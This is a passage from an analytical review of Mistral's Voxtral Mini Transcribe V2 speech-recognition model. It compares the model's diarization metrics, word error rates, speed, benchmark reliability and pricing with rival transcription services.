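Mistral hasn't disclosed how V2 handles recordings up to its three-hour limit. At 12.5 vectors a second, three hours of audio would take 135,000 positions, more than four times the capacity of the 2025 models. Either V2 has a much longer context, or the service splits long recordings and joins the results. If it splits them, it also has to work out that "speaker 1" in one part is the same person as "speaker 3" in the next, which is another source of errors. Customers who move to Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 may have to split long recordings themselves, since Mistral limits that model to 60 minutes.

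When two people talk at once, V2 usually transcribes only one of them, according to Mistral AI's launch post. If a colleague in a meeting says "no, Thursday" while the chair is still talking about Tuesday, the transcript may include Tuesday but omit the correction.

Missed speech is a common problem in diarization. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* compares five diarization systems on 196.6 hours of audio in five languages. Missed speech was the largest source of error, followed by confusion between speakers, especially in recordings with many people. Even the best system, from pyannoteAI, had a diarization error rate of 11.2%.

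### How to score speaker labels

The diarization error rate (DER) measures speaker errors in time. An evaluator matches the model's anonymous labels to the real speakers in the way that gives the fewest errors, and then calculates

DER = (missed speech + false speech + confused speech) / total speech

All four quantities are in seconds. Missed speech is speech the model assigned to no speaker, false speech is silence or noise it marked as speech, and confused speech is speech it assigned to the wrong speaker. DER does not measure whether the words are transcribed correctly.

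The concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate (cpWER) measures speaker errors in words. It comes from the CHiME-6 competition. *Investigation of End-To-End Speaker-Attributed ASR for Continuous Multi-Talker Recordings* (2020) describes the calculation in four steps:

1. Join all the words of each real speaker into one text.
2. Join all the words under each of the model's labels into one text.
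3. Calculate the word error rate for every possible pairing of speakers and labels.
4. Keep the lowest result.

Suppose Ana and Ben are arranging an appointment. The model transcribes every word correctly but labels Ana's second turn as Ben's. Each word takes 0.4 seconds.

| Words | Number | Length | Real speaker | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can you come in on Tuesday at nine | 8 | 3.2 s | Ana | Speaker 1 |
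| No I work on Tuesdays | 5 | 2.0 s | Ben | Speaker 2 |
| Then what about Friday | 4 | 1.6 s | Ana | Speaker 2 |
| Friday is fine | 3 | 1.2 s | Ben | Speaker 2 |

The ordinary word error rate is 0%, because all 20 words are correct and in order. The DER is 1.6 seconds out of 8, or 20%.

For cpWER, the evaluator first pairs Ana with speaker 1 and Ben with speaker 2. Ana's text lacks four words, which count as deletions, and Ben's has four extra words, which count as insertions. The total is eight errors in 20 words, or 40%. The opposite pairing has 18 errors, or 90%, so the cpWER is the lower rate, 40%.

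A misattributed word counts twice in cpWER, once where it is missing and once where it doesn't belong. Ordinary recognition errors count too. If the model had also written "five" instead of "nine", the cpWER would be 45%, and you couldn't tell from that figure which errors were misrecognized words and which were words given to the wrong speaker. A cpWER of 30% therefore doesn't mean that the model gave 30% of the words to the wrong person.

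### Mistral's results for V2

At launch, Mistral AI used DER. It described V2's diarization as state of the art and compared V2 with rival services by their average DER on six test sets:

| Test set | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Switchboard and CallHome | Telephone conversations in English |
| AMI-IHM | Meetings in English, with a headset microphone for each person |
| AMI-SDM | The same meetings, recorded by one distant microphone |
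| SBCSAE | Everyday conversations in American English |
| TalkBank | Conversations in German, Spanish, English, Chinese and Japanese |

In October 2026, Mistral AI switched to cpWER. It kept Switchboard, CallHome and both versions of AMI, dropped the other two sets and added AISHELL-4, a collection of Mandarin meetings. These were the averages:

| Model | cpWER |
|---|---|
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 18.4% |
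| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 18.6% |
| Pyannote Orchestrator (Precision 3) | 19.0% |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 20.3% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 23.0% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | 30.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 38.4% |

V2 came sixth out of seven. Some of the models above it are newer, but Scribe v2 was already available when V2 launched, and V2 made 34% more errors than Scribe v2. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that V2's diarization was state of the art, even allowing for the change of metric and test sets. Mistral had no obvious reason to make its old model look bad next to a rival, so the comparison is probably fair to V2.

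Part of the 30.9% comes from ordinary recognition errors. V2's word error rate on CallHome is 12.7% without speaker labels. If that were typical of all five sets, about 18 points would remain. Each misattributed word counts twice, so about 9% of the words would be under the wrong speaker. The estimate is rough, because words that V2 omits during overlapping speech also add to the total.

Mistakes in the test sets raise the figure further. Artificial Analysis removed AMI-SDM from its accuracy test in February 2026 because of the quality of the transcripts. Errors in a reference transcript affect every model, so they distort the absolute numbers more than the ranking.

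The Small version of Voxtral Transcribe 3 makes 40% fewer errors than V2, and the Mini version is only 0.2 points behind Small. A bigger decoder therefore seems to contribute little to diarization. Most of the improvement over V2 more likely comes from better training or more data with speaker labels.

### Why Mistral abandoned timing-based scores

In its December post, Mistral AI argues that timing-based metrics such as DER have shortcomings and that evaluators should use transcript-based metrics instead. The company had used a timing-based score to promote V2 ten months earlier.

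In the appointment example, suppose a second model attributes every word to the right person but ends each of the four turns half a second late, in the pause before the next one. It has marked two seconds of silence as speech, so its DER is 2 / 8, or 25%, which is worse than the 20% of the model that attributed Ana's words to Ben. But its cpWER is 0%, against 40% for that model, and anyone reading the minutes would prefer the second model's transcript.

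AssemblyAI found larger disagreements between DER and cpWER in real recordings. In a clip from an AMI meeting, every word was correct and under the right speaker, so the cpWER was 0%, but the DER was 51.5% because the software had grouped the speech into readable paragraphs. In a clip from a dinner party, one guest was missing from the transcript, yet the DER was 15.1% and the cpWER 30.7%. These clips show that a low DER can miss a serious error, but not how often the two metrics disagree, because AssemblyAI sells transcription and chose them to make its case.

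Mistral also has a commercial interest, since its new model leads on the metric it now recommends. But researchers without a product to sell had already made similar arguments. *Once more Diarization* (2024) uses cpWER instead of DER partly because DER overlooks some errors in overlapping speech. If two people talk at once and the model swaps their labels, the DER doesn't change because the model still has the right two people talking. The cpWER rises because the words are under the wrong names. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) recommends cpWER for systems that produce a transcript with speaker labels but don't necessarily mark exact times, which is roughly what most buyers want from V2.

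DER is still useful when the times themselves matter, for example when measuring how long each person spoke in a debate or when cutting a recording into separate clips.

Artificial Analysis uses a third measure, the word diarization error rate (WDER):

WDER = (words under the wrong speaker + words under no speaker) / scored words

In the appointment example, the WDER is 4 / 20, or 20%, because each misattributed word counts once. A misspelled word under the right speaker doesn't count, so WDER separates speaker errors from recognition errors better than cpWER does. Inaccurate timing can still turn a correct label into an error, because the evaluator checks which speaker the model assigned to the moment each word was spoken.

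Artificial Analysis' test has 97 English conversations with two to eight people, 6.8 hours in total. Some are real and some synthetic, and most are private. The services aren't given the number of speakers in advance. The Diarization Index in *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* is the average WDER for conversations with two speakers, three or four speakers, and five to eight speakers, with each group weighted equally. For choosing a service to produce labelled minutes of English meetings, this index is more useful than Mistral's cpWER average, which includes Mandarin and combines speaker errors with wrongly transcribed words. For someone who records only interviews, the two-speaker results are more useful than the overall index, because they make up only a third of it.

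## How accurate and fast the batch model is beside rival services

In English, Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 is more accurate than four of the five services that Mistral named as rivals at launch, but clearly less accurate than the fifth, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2. In its launch post, Mistral reported a word error rate of about 4% on FLEURS. It said that V2 was more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Transcribe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AssemblyAI's Universal and Deepgram's Nova, and that it matched Scribe v2 on quality while processing audio about three times as fast. In the highlights at the top of the post, Mistral also claimed "the lowest word error rate" for V2, which is hard to reconcile with only matching Scribe.

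### The 4% on FLEURS

The 4% figure covers only ten of V2's 13 languages, most likely all except Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Those ten average 4.05%, compared with 5.90% for all 13.

Any other ten languages would have a higher average. Replacing Chinese with Hindi gives the next lowest, 4.35%. If Mistral had picked the ten languages with the most speakers, Hindi and Arabic would replace Dutch and Italian, and the average would be about 5.7%. The advertised figure is therefore correct for V2's ten best languages but too low for the full list.

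The selection doesn't exaggerate V2's lead over other models, though. On the same ten languages, Whisper averages 4.8% and GPT-4o mini Transcribe 6.1%. V2 leads Whisper by 0.8 percentage points there, compared with 2.3 on all 13.

### Whisper and GPT-4o mini Transcribe, language by language

On FLEURS, V2 beats Whisper in all 13 languages and GPT-4o mini Transcribe in 12 of them. The table gives error rates in percent from *Voxtral Realtime*, starting with the languages where V2 leads GPT-4o mini Transcribe by the most on FLEURS. The Chinese and Japanese figures are character error rates.

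| Language | FLEURS: V2 | FLEURS: GPT-4o mini | Common Voice: V2 | Common Voice: GPT-4o mini | Common Voice: Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.30 | 15.43 | 9.04 | 14.81 | 14.88 |
| Korean | 12.29 | 19.46 | 20.29 | 32.90 | 20.86 |
| Japanese | 4.14 | 9.89 | 12.87 | 18.53 | 15.80 |
| French | 4.32 | 5.84 | 7.21 | 9.77 | 11.33 |
| Portuguese | 3.56 | 5.04 | 6.58 | 9.70 | 7.17 |
| Dutch | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.38 | 7.89 | 5.83 |
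| Spanish | 2.63 | 3.41 | 3.93 | 5.54 | 5.66 |
| Italian | 2.17 | 2.82 | 4.15 | 5.75 | 6.81 |
| Russian | 4.75 | 5.30 | 5.18 | 8.49 | 6.76 |
| German | 3.54 | 4.07 | 4.35 | 6.05 | 6.25 |
| Arabic | 13.54 | 13.99 | 46.06 | 51.06 | 50.58 |
| English | 3.32 | 3.65 | 8.61 | 10.89 | 22.91 |
| Hindi | 10.33 | 8.39 | 10.26 | 23.90 | 46.75 |

Chinese, Korean and Japanese account for almost 80% of V2's lead over GPT-4o mini Transcribe on FLEURS. On the other ten languages, V2 has an average error rate of 5.3%, compared with 5.9% for OpenAI's model. Mistral's claim that V2 "significantly outpaces competitors" outside English is well supported for East Asian languages, at least against this competitor, but in German or Russian the difference is about half a percentage point.

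Hindi is the exception on FLEURS, where OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Transcribe makes 19% fewer errors than V2. V2's Hindi error rate is about 10% on both FLEURS and Common Voice, while GPT-4o mini Transcribe's rises from 8% on FLEURS to 24% on Common Voice, so these results don't establish which model is better in Hindi. V2 beats both rivals in all 13 languages on Common Voice, but its undisclosed training data may include similar recordings.

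Another reason for caution about OpenAI's scores is that Mistral's paper lists GPT-4o mini Transcribe among live services, so the scores may not reflect how well the model transcribes a finished file.

On the paper's 14 other English test sets, V2 beats Whisper on all 14 and GPT-4o mini Transcribe on 12. The exceptions are VoxPopuli, where V2 and GPT-4o mini Transcribe are practically tied, and Switchboard.

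Mistral also claims in its launch post that V2 "maintains transcription accuracy" in places such as factory floors and busy call centres. The closest test in the paper is the noisy CHiME-4 set, where V2 has an error rate of 10.42%, against 10.88% for Whisper. V2 makes 4% fewer errors than Whisper on that set, compared with 13% fewer across the ten short English sets. Noise seems to be one of the conditions where V2 improves least on the older model.

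The paper has no results for the batch version of Scribe v2, the rival that matters most. It covers only Scribe v2 Realtime, which has an average error rate of 7.33% on short English clips, against 7.27% for Mistral's V2. A live model normally makes more errors than a batch model from the same company, so this near-tie casts doubt on the claim that V2 matches Scribe v2 in English.

### English accuracy in an independent test

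Artificial Analysis has tested V2 and all five rivals through their public APIs, using the same eight hours of English as in its streaming test. These were the results in November 2026. The last column converts the measured speed into the time needed to transcribe an hour of audio.

| Model | Word error rate | Speed factor | Time for one hour of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 2.2% | 85.5 | 42 s |
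| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | 3.6% | 105.1 | 34 s |
| AssemblyAI Universal | 3.8% | 100.1 | 36 s |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | 4.5% | 71.9 | 50 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 68.2 | 53 s |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 5.2% | 564.4 | 6 s |

V2 makes 64% more errors than Scribe v2. In an hour of speech at 150 words a minute, or 9,000 words, that is about 320 errors for V2 and 200 for Scribe, a difference that someone correcting transcripts by hand would notice.

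Mistral's claims about the other four services hold in English. V2 makes 20% fewer errors than GPT-4o mini Transcribe and about 30% fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nova-3. V2 and Universal are best treated as equals, because V2's lead is only 0.2 points, or about 18 words in an hour of speech, and published scores can shift by more than that. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave StepAudio 3 ASR an error rate of 1.7% in September. By November the same index listed it at 2.5%, although Artificial Analysis had announced no new scoring rules since May. The StepFun service may have changed between those dates.

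Mistral also chose to leave more accurate models from Google and AssemblyAI out of its comparison. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an error rate of 2.9%, and AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro, with 3.1%, are both more accurate than V2. OpenAI's full-size GPT-4o Transcribe, at 4.0%, is less accurate than V2. Comparing V2 with smaller models is reasonable for judging value for money, but it doesn't support the claim of "the lowest word error rate".

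Two weeks after the launch, Artificial Analysis' independent ranking, *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), already contradicted that phrase for English. Scribe v2 came first at 2.3%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 2.9%. Mistral's own Voxtral Small, released seven months before V2, came third at 3.0%.

### Is V2 three times as fast as Scribe?

The speed factor in the table is the length of a recording divided by the time the service takes to return the transcript. Artificial Analysis includes network time and reports the median over the previous seven days. V2's factor of 105.1 is 23% higher than Scribe's 85.5. To be three times as fast as Scribe, V2 would have needed a factor of about 257.

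The November figures show that a customer could no longer count on anything close to a threefold difference in speed, but they don't prove that the claim was false in February. Mistral's launch post doesn't describe the test behind the claim, and an API's speed depends on how many servers a company assigns to a model and how many customers share them. Since February, ElevenLabs may have made Scribe v2 faster, and Mistral may have reduced the capacity for V2, which it deprecated at the end of October.

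The difference in speed hardly matters for a single file. V2 would finish a three-hour recording, the longest it accepts, in about 1 minute 43 seconds, and Scribe v2 would need about 2 minutes 6 seconds. A company with a large archive can send many files at once, so the number of simultaneous requests a provider allows may matter more than the time per file. Nova-3 is more than five times as fast as V2 but makes 44% more errors.

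### V2 beside the newest models

By November 2026, V2 was in the middle of the Artificial Analysis table, where 29 of the 68 entries had a lower error rate. The rank is only a rough guide because the table lists some models more than once, under different providers.

The next table adds results from Mistral AI's October test on 45 FLEURS languages. Ranges in that column cover the averages with and without the language stated in the request. A dash means the model wasn't in the test. V2 was left out because it supports only 13 languages.

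| Model | English error rate | Speed factor | FLEURS, 45 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | 1.7% | 20.0 | – |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v3 | 1.9% | 55.9 | – |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 2.0% | 341.6 | 4.0–4.1% |
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 2.1% | 48.5 | 4.0–4.1% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 2.2% | 83.1 | 4.5–4.6% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.2% | 85.5 | 4.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.6% | 102.5 | 4.5–6.1% |
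| Voxtral Small (2025) | 2.8% | 62.5 | – |
| OpenAI GPT Transcribe | 3.3% | 63.6 | 5.6–6.3% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | 3.6% | 105.1 | – |
| Voxtral Mini (2025) | 3.8% | 52.4 | – |

Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3, V2's official replacement, makes 39% fewer errors than V2 in English but is about a fifth slower. It ties with Scribe v2 in English and is slightly ahead of it on FLEURS. Mistral's February claim about matching Scribe v2 therefore came true one generation later, after ElevenLabs had released Scribe v3.

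Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 is only 0.1 points better than Mini in English but half a point better across the 45 languages, so its larger language model seems to help most outside English. In its post on how the new models work, Mistral AI writes that Small matches Microsoft's model on FLEURS and beats the other four rivals it tested. The averages support this, and the two models also score almost the same in Artificial Analysis's English results, but Microsoft's is seven times as fast.

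Mistral's 2025 model Voxtral Small makes 22% fewer errors than V2 in English, and the smaller Voxtral Mini, also from 2025, is only 0.2 points behind V2. V2's main advantages over the first generation are therefore its speed, four extra languages and functions such as speaker labels. Voxtral Small also has open weights, so an organisation that wants accurate English transcripts on its own servers can download it without asking Mistral.

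### Faulty reference transcripts

V2 averages 7.27% on short English clips in Mistral's paper and 3.6% in the test by Artificial Analysis. Much of the difference comes from mistakes in the original reference transcripts of VoxPopuli and Earnings-22, which Artificial Analysis corrected by hand. In one clip from the European Parliament, the speaker begins with "Thank you Mr President", but the reference leaves out "Thank you". This changes the score as follows:

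| Model's output | Errors against the original reference (16 words) | Errors against the corrected reference (18 words) |
|---|---|---|
| With "Thank you" | 2 insertions, 12.5% | 0% |
| Without "Thank you" | 0% | 2 deletions, 11.1% |

With the original reference, the model that transcribes the speech correctly gets the worse score.

After Artificial Analysis corrected the transcripts, error rates fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on Earnings-22. If V2 improved by the average amount, its error rates in Mistral's paper would drop from 6.8% to about 3.3% on VoxPopuli and from 11.7% to about 6.1% on long recordings from Earnings-22. This estimate is rough because the two teams used different selections of recordings, but it removes most of the difference between their results.

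The corrections also changed the gaps between models. On VoxPopuli, Whisper large-v3 improved by 5.1 points and Voxtral Small by 4.6, while Google's Chirp 2 got 1.4 points worse. Whisper's gain was 1.6 points above the average, so the faulty transcripts had hurt its original score more than most. They may therefore account for part of V2's 2.8-point lead over Whisper on the original VoxPopuli.

On the index as a whole, V2 still makes 12% fewer errors than the best-scoring copy of Whisper large-v3, which has an error rate of 4.1%. This is almost the same advantage as in Mistral's paper. Artificial Analysis lists the same Whisper model at 4.5% from one provider and 10.1% from another, presumably because the providers run it with different software or settings. V2's advantage over "Whisper" therefore depends on which service produced the Whisper score.

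### How normalisers change a score

Normalisation can affect the error rate more than the choice of model. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) gives an extreme example, using recordings from aircraft cockpits, where pilots read out many numbers and call signs. The same transcripts from the largest Whisper model had an error rate of 68.5% before the English normaliser processed the texts and 52.1% afterwards.

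Most evaluators use the normaliser that OpenAI published with Whisper. It has detailed rules for English but only basic ones for other languages, as both *mu-bench* (2026) and *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) point out. For example, if a French speaker says "quatre-vingt-dix-sept" and the reference spells it out, the basic rules remove the hyphens and leave four words in the reference. A model that correctly writes "97" then gets four errors, one substitution and three deletions.

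The basic rules can also hide real errors. Hindi writes most vowels as signs attached to consonants, and Whisper's rules remove these signs, so two different words can become identical before scoring. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* cites earlier research that found this made results for Indian scripts look artificially good. Mistral's paper doesn't describe the normaliser behind its FLEURS scores, which is one more reason to treat the Hindi results of V2 and GPT-4o mini Transcribe with caution. For Voxtral 3, Mistral has published its multilingual normaliser, so others can at least check the rules.

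Even in English, the standard rules don't cover every case. Artificial Analysis had to add a rule so that "1405 553 272" and "1405553272" count as the same number. It still treats "$71.50" and "seventy-one fifty" as different, because the second omits the currency. Between February and November, the listed error rate of Voxtral Small fell from 3.0% to 2.8% and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.1% to 2.9%. The firm's revised rules probably explain at least part of these drops.

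### Models that have learned the test

A model can also score well because its developers trained it on the test recordings or on very similar ones. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) at Hume AI, a company that develops voice models, looked for signs of this in 11 open models.

Their main test uses the mistakes in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts. A model that transcribes the audio should rarely reproduce a mistake that contradicts it. To find the mistakes, the researchers ran four models on each clip and marked the places where all four transcripts differed from the reference. In clips that people had also checked, the human corrections included 93% of these places. About 40% of all clips contained at least one suspected mistake, affecting roughly 3% of the words.

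The models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli reproduced the mistakes most often, in 18% to 30% of cases. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird report in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that six of the 11 models left out the thanks from a clip that begins "Thank you Mr President", as the faulty reference does. All 11 included it when a synthetic voice unconnected to the parliament spoke the same sentence. The six models could evidently recognise the words, but something in the original recording led them to omit the thanks.

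The researchers also silenced numbers in the recordings. On LibriSpeech, some of the best-scoring models still wrote the missing number in about 30% to 40% of cases. Although context makes some numbers easy to guess, guessing alone can't explain this result, because the models wrote the missing number less often on new recordings from the same kind of source.

Lebryk and colleagues tested the open Voxtral Mini from 2025, but not V2. The older model correctly wrote "Thank you, Mr. President", and they used it as one of the four models that identified mistakes. This is mildly encouraging for V2, though Mistral may have trained the later model on different data. The results from Artificial Analysis are better evidence. Half of that index comes from private recordings, and V2's lead over Whisper is about as large there as on Mistral's public test sets. If V2 owed much of its accuracy to familiar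 test recordings, its lead should have shrunk.

Private recordings only partly solve the problem. In May 2026, the Open ASR Leaderboard added about 30 hours of them from the companies Appen and DataoceanAI. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) acknowledges that developers could still gain an advantage by training on similar data from these suppliers. The leaderboard therefore leaves the private sets out of its default average.

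### Harder recordings and exact values

The private half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of prompts that participants read aloud, about 70% of them in quiet rooms. Meetings are much harder to transcribe. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) reports these error rates for three rival services on recorded conversations among several people. CHiME-6 contains recordings of real dinner parties.

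| Model | Clean | Noisy | CHiME-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 30.4% | 35.8% | 35.0% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 31.9% | 39.7% | 39.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 31.7% | 50.3% | 82.6% |

Scribe v2 has an error rate of 2.2% on the English index but gets about a third of the words wrong here. Nova-3 matches Universal-3 Pro on clean recordings but has twice its error rate on the dinner party recordings. The study doesn't include V2, so its 3.6% on the index is weak evidence of how it would compare with these services in a noisy meeting.

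Two services with the same error rate can also differ in which words they get wrong. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, describe a test with 300 workplace recordings that contain 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers, file paths and amounts of money. Whisper large-v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet both had a word error rate of about 10%, but Whisper got 87.3% of the values right and Parakeet 78.8%. A company choosing between V2 and Universal, which are 0.2 points apart on the English index, would learn far more from a trial with its own account numbers and product names than from that gap.

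## What transcription costs

Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 is cheap, but Mistral overstated its price advantage. At launch, Mistral advertised "the lowest price point" and said V2 cost one-fifth as much as ElevenLabs' Scribe v2. AssemblyAI appears to have offered a cheaper service that same day, and at the prices ElevenLabs has charged since June, V2 costs at least four-fifths as much as Scribe v2.

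The table applies the list prices to three jobs. The call centre has 100 agents who each spend five hours a day on the phone, 20 days a month, which makes 10,000 hours of calls.

| Job | V2 ($0.003 a minute) | Voxtral Realtime ($0.006 a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | $0.18 | $0.36 |
| Archive of 1,000 hours | $180 | $360 |
| Call centre, one month | $1,800 | $3,600 |

In August 2026, Mistral AI's *Pricing* listed "Enterprise APIs", which give customers control over the region where Mistral processes their data, at 75% above list price for some services. If V2 is one of those services, an hour of audio would cost $0.315 and the call centre's month would cost $3,150.

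### Putting prices in the same unit

Providers charge by the second, minute or hour of audio, by the token, or by the second of computing time. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* converts all these prices to dollars per 1,000 minutes of audio. Multiplying that figure by 0.06 gives the hourly price, so V2's $3.00 becomes $0.18.

For a model with token prices, the conversion is

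price per minute = (60 × a × p_in + n × p_out) / 1,000,000

Here a is the number of audio tokens per second, n is the number of transcript tokens per minute, and p_in and p_out are the prices of a million input and output tokens. CloudPrice, a price comparison site, lists Mistral's open Voxtral Mini from 2025 on Amazon's cloud at $0.04 per million tokens for both input and output. A minute of audio takes 750 tokens and its transcript about 200, so 1,000 minutes would cost about 4 cents. The hosting company DeepInfra charges $1.00 for the same model and amount of audio. The gap is large enough that it would be wise to check whether Amazon bills audio separately.

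With token pricing, the cost also depends on how much the model writes. Artificial Analysis lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at $7.72 per 1,000 minutes on its low setting and $18.15 on its high setting, presumably because the model then produces more reasoning tokens, which customers also pay for.

For computing time, the conversion uses the speed factor:

price per minute of audio = price per minute of computing / speed factor

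Baseten, which rents out GPUs for running models, lists an Nvidia L4 at $0.01414 a minute in *Pricing built for growth*. If the L4 transcribed recordings at ten times the speed of speech, a minute of audio would cost $0.0014. Baseten also charges for the time a model takes to start up, so occasional short jobs cost more than this estimate.

Rounding up the billed duration can greatly increase the cost of short clips. *Speech-to-text API pricing guide (2026)*, written for AssemblyAI (Foster, 2026), gives the example of an 11-second voice command. At V2's rate, a million of these would cost $550 with billing to the exact second, $750 with a 15-second minimum and $3,000 with rounding up to the minute. The difference is negligible for hour-long recordings.

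### The comparison with Scribe v2

V2 would have cost one-fifth as much as Scribe v2 only if ElevenLabs had charged $0.90 an hour. The prices published around that time were less than half that. A Plisio article that was online a week before Mistral's launch gives $0.40 for the original Scribe. LLM Reference, a site that tracks model prices, gave a base price of $0.22 for Scribe v2 in June. By November, ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* listed it at $0.20.

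V2 costs 45%, 82% and 90% of these prices respectively. Including extras doesn't make the claim true either. In November, custom vocabulary added $0.05 an hour to the price of Scribe v2 and transcript editing added $0.07, bringing the total to $0.32. V2 would still cost more than half that.

ElevenLabs may have charged more in February than in June, so the exact ratio at launch is uncertain. But its price seems unlikely to have fallen from $0.90 to $0.22 in four months. Mistral may have confused "one-fifth the cost" with "one-fifth cheaper", since $0.18 is 18% less than $0.22.

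The saving is also small compared with the cost of correcting a transcript. V2 makes about 120 more errors than Scribe v2 in an hour of English speech. If an editor needs five seconds to fix each one, V2 saves two cents on transcription but adds ten minutes of work, or $3.33 at $20 an hour. Its lower price is worthwhile only if nobody will correct the text, as in a searchable archive.

### The lowest price

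AssemblyAI's cheapest rate was probably already below V2's on launch day. CostBench's *AssemblyAI Pricing Change* (2026) recorded prices from $0.15 an hour just before a change on 4 February. CostBench collects prices automatically, and the same entry shows AssemblyAI's top price rising to $75 an hour, which is almost certainly a mistake. But VoxRater found the same $0.15 rate on AssemblyAI's price list on 31 May, for Universal-2.

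These were the November prices that Artificial Analysis listed for V2, the five rivals in Mistral's launch comparison, and Microsoft's newer model:

| Model | Per 1,000 minutes | Archive of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | $1.67 | $100 |
| AssemblyAI Universal | $2.50 | $150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $2.51 | $151 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | $3.00 | $180 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | $3.00 | $180 |
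| Scribe v2 | $3.67 | $220 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | $4.30 | $258 |

The Scribe v2 figure matches ElevenLabs' June price, not its current one. At $0.20 an hour, the archive would cost $200.

Of the 68 entries in the full list, 26 were cheaper than V2, and seven of those also had a lower error rate in English. The seven include MAI-Transcribe-2 and xAI's Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0, both at $1.67. Mistral's launch claim of "the best price-performance of any transcription API" is therefore not true for English now, though it may have been in February.

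One of the cheaper entries is Mistral's own Voxtral Mini from 2025. Because its weights are open, hosting companies can compete on price, and DeepInfra offers it for a third of V2's price.

### Speaker labels and other extras

Mistral lists a single price for V2 and no surcharge for speaker labels, word timestamps or context biasing. Some rivals charge for these separately, as Deepgram already did two days before V2 launched (Laznik, 2026, *Deepgram pricing*).

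The next table shows what it cost to transcribe an hour of audio in November, based on ElevenLabs' price list, Foster's guide and, for the extras, Deepgram's *Pricing*. ElevenLabs lists no separate charge for speaker labels.

| Model | Transcript only | With speaker labels | With labels and custom vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-2 | $0.15 | $0.17 | $0.17 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | $0.18 | $0.18 | $0.18 |
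| Scribe v2 and v3 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.25 |
| AssemblyAI-STT-3.7 | $0.21 | $0.23 | $0.28 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | $0.26 | $0.38 | $0.46 |

V2 compares better on price when a customer needs these features. It costs 30% less than Nova-3 for plain text and 61% less with both features. Universal-2 is still a cent cheaper than V2. For the call centre, labelled transcripts of a month's calls would cost $1,800 with V2, $2,300 with AssemblyAI's newest model and about $3,800 with Nova-3.

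Microsoft includes diarization free with batch transcription on its Azure cloud but charges extra for it with live transcription, according to *Enterprise-grade voice intelligence you can trust at global scale*. OpenAI's newest batch model, gpt-transcribe, costs $0.27 an hour, and Google Cloud's cheapest batch option costs $0.18, the same as V2.

A call centre that records the agent and the customer on separate channels doesn't need diarization, because the channel shows who is speaking. But AssemblyAI and Deepgram bill each channel as a full recording, so a ten-minute stereo call is billed as 20 minutes. With Nova-3, transcribing both channels of an hour-long call costs $0.52, which is more than transcribing a single mixed recording with speaker labels.

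### Live transcription

Voxtral Realtime's price was near the middle of the market in June but is less competitive now. Artificial Analysis tested streaming services that month and found prices from $2 to $17 per 1,000 minutes. Voxtral Realtime cost $6, Cartesia's Ink-2 cost $4, and ElevenLabs's Scribe v2 Realtime cost $6.50. ElevenLabs has since cut Scribe's price to the equivalent of $3.67, which makes Voxtral 64% more expensive than Scribe.

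These are list prices from November, mostly from Foster:

| Service | One hour | Call centre, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics Melia 1 | $0.20 | $2,000 |
| Scribe v3 Live | $0.22 | $2,200 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 (promotional price) | $0.29 | $2,880 |
| AssemblyAI-STT-3.7-Realtime | $0.30 | $3,000 |
| Voxtral Realtime | $0.36 | $3,600 |
| Google Cloud, standard | $0.96 | Up to $9,600 |
| OpenAI gpt-live-transcribe | $1.02 | $10,200 |

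Deepgram's regular price is $0.46 an hour, which would put it above Voxtral.

Voxtral Realtime can't label speakers, and working around this is expensive. A call centre could send the agent's and the customer's audio as two separate streams, but that doubles the price to $0.72 an hour. Transcribing the call live and then sending the recording to V2 for labels would cost $0.54. AssemblyAI charges $0.42 for live text with speaker labels, and Deepgram $0.41 at its promotional price. For captions, Mistral suggests running a fast and a slow stream side by side, which also costs $0.72.

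The bill can also depend on how a provider counts time. AssemblyAI charges for as long as the connection is open, even if no audio arrives. If the call centre kept a connection open throughout each agent's eight-hour shift, it would pay for eight hours instead of five, and its monthly bill would rise from $3,000 to $4,800. Mistral lists its price per minute of audio input, which suggests that an idle connection costs nothing.

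### When self-hosting Voxtral Realtime is cheaper

Anyone who runs the open weights on a rented GPU pays for the GPU, however many streams it handles:

cost per hour of audio = GPU price per hour / average number of simultaneous streams

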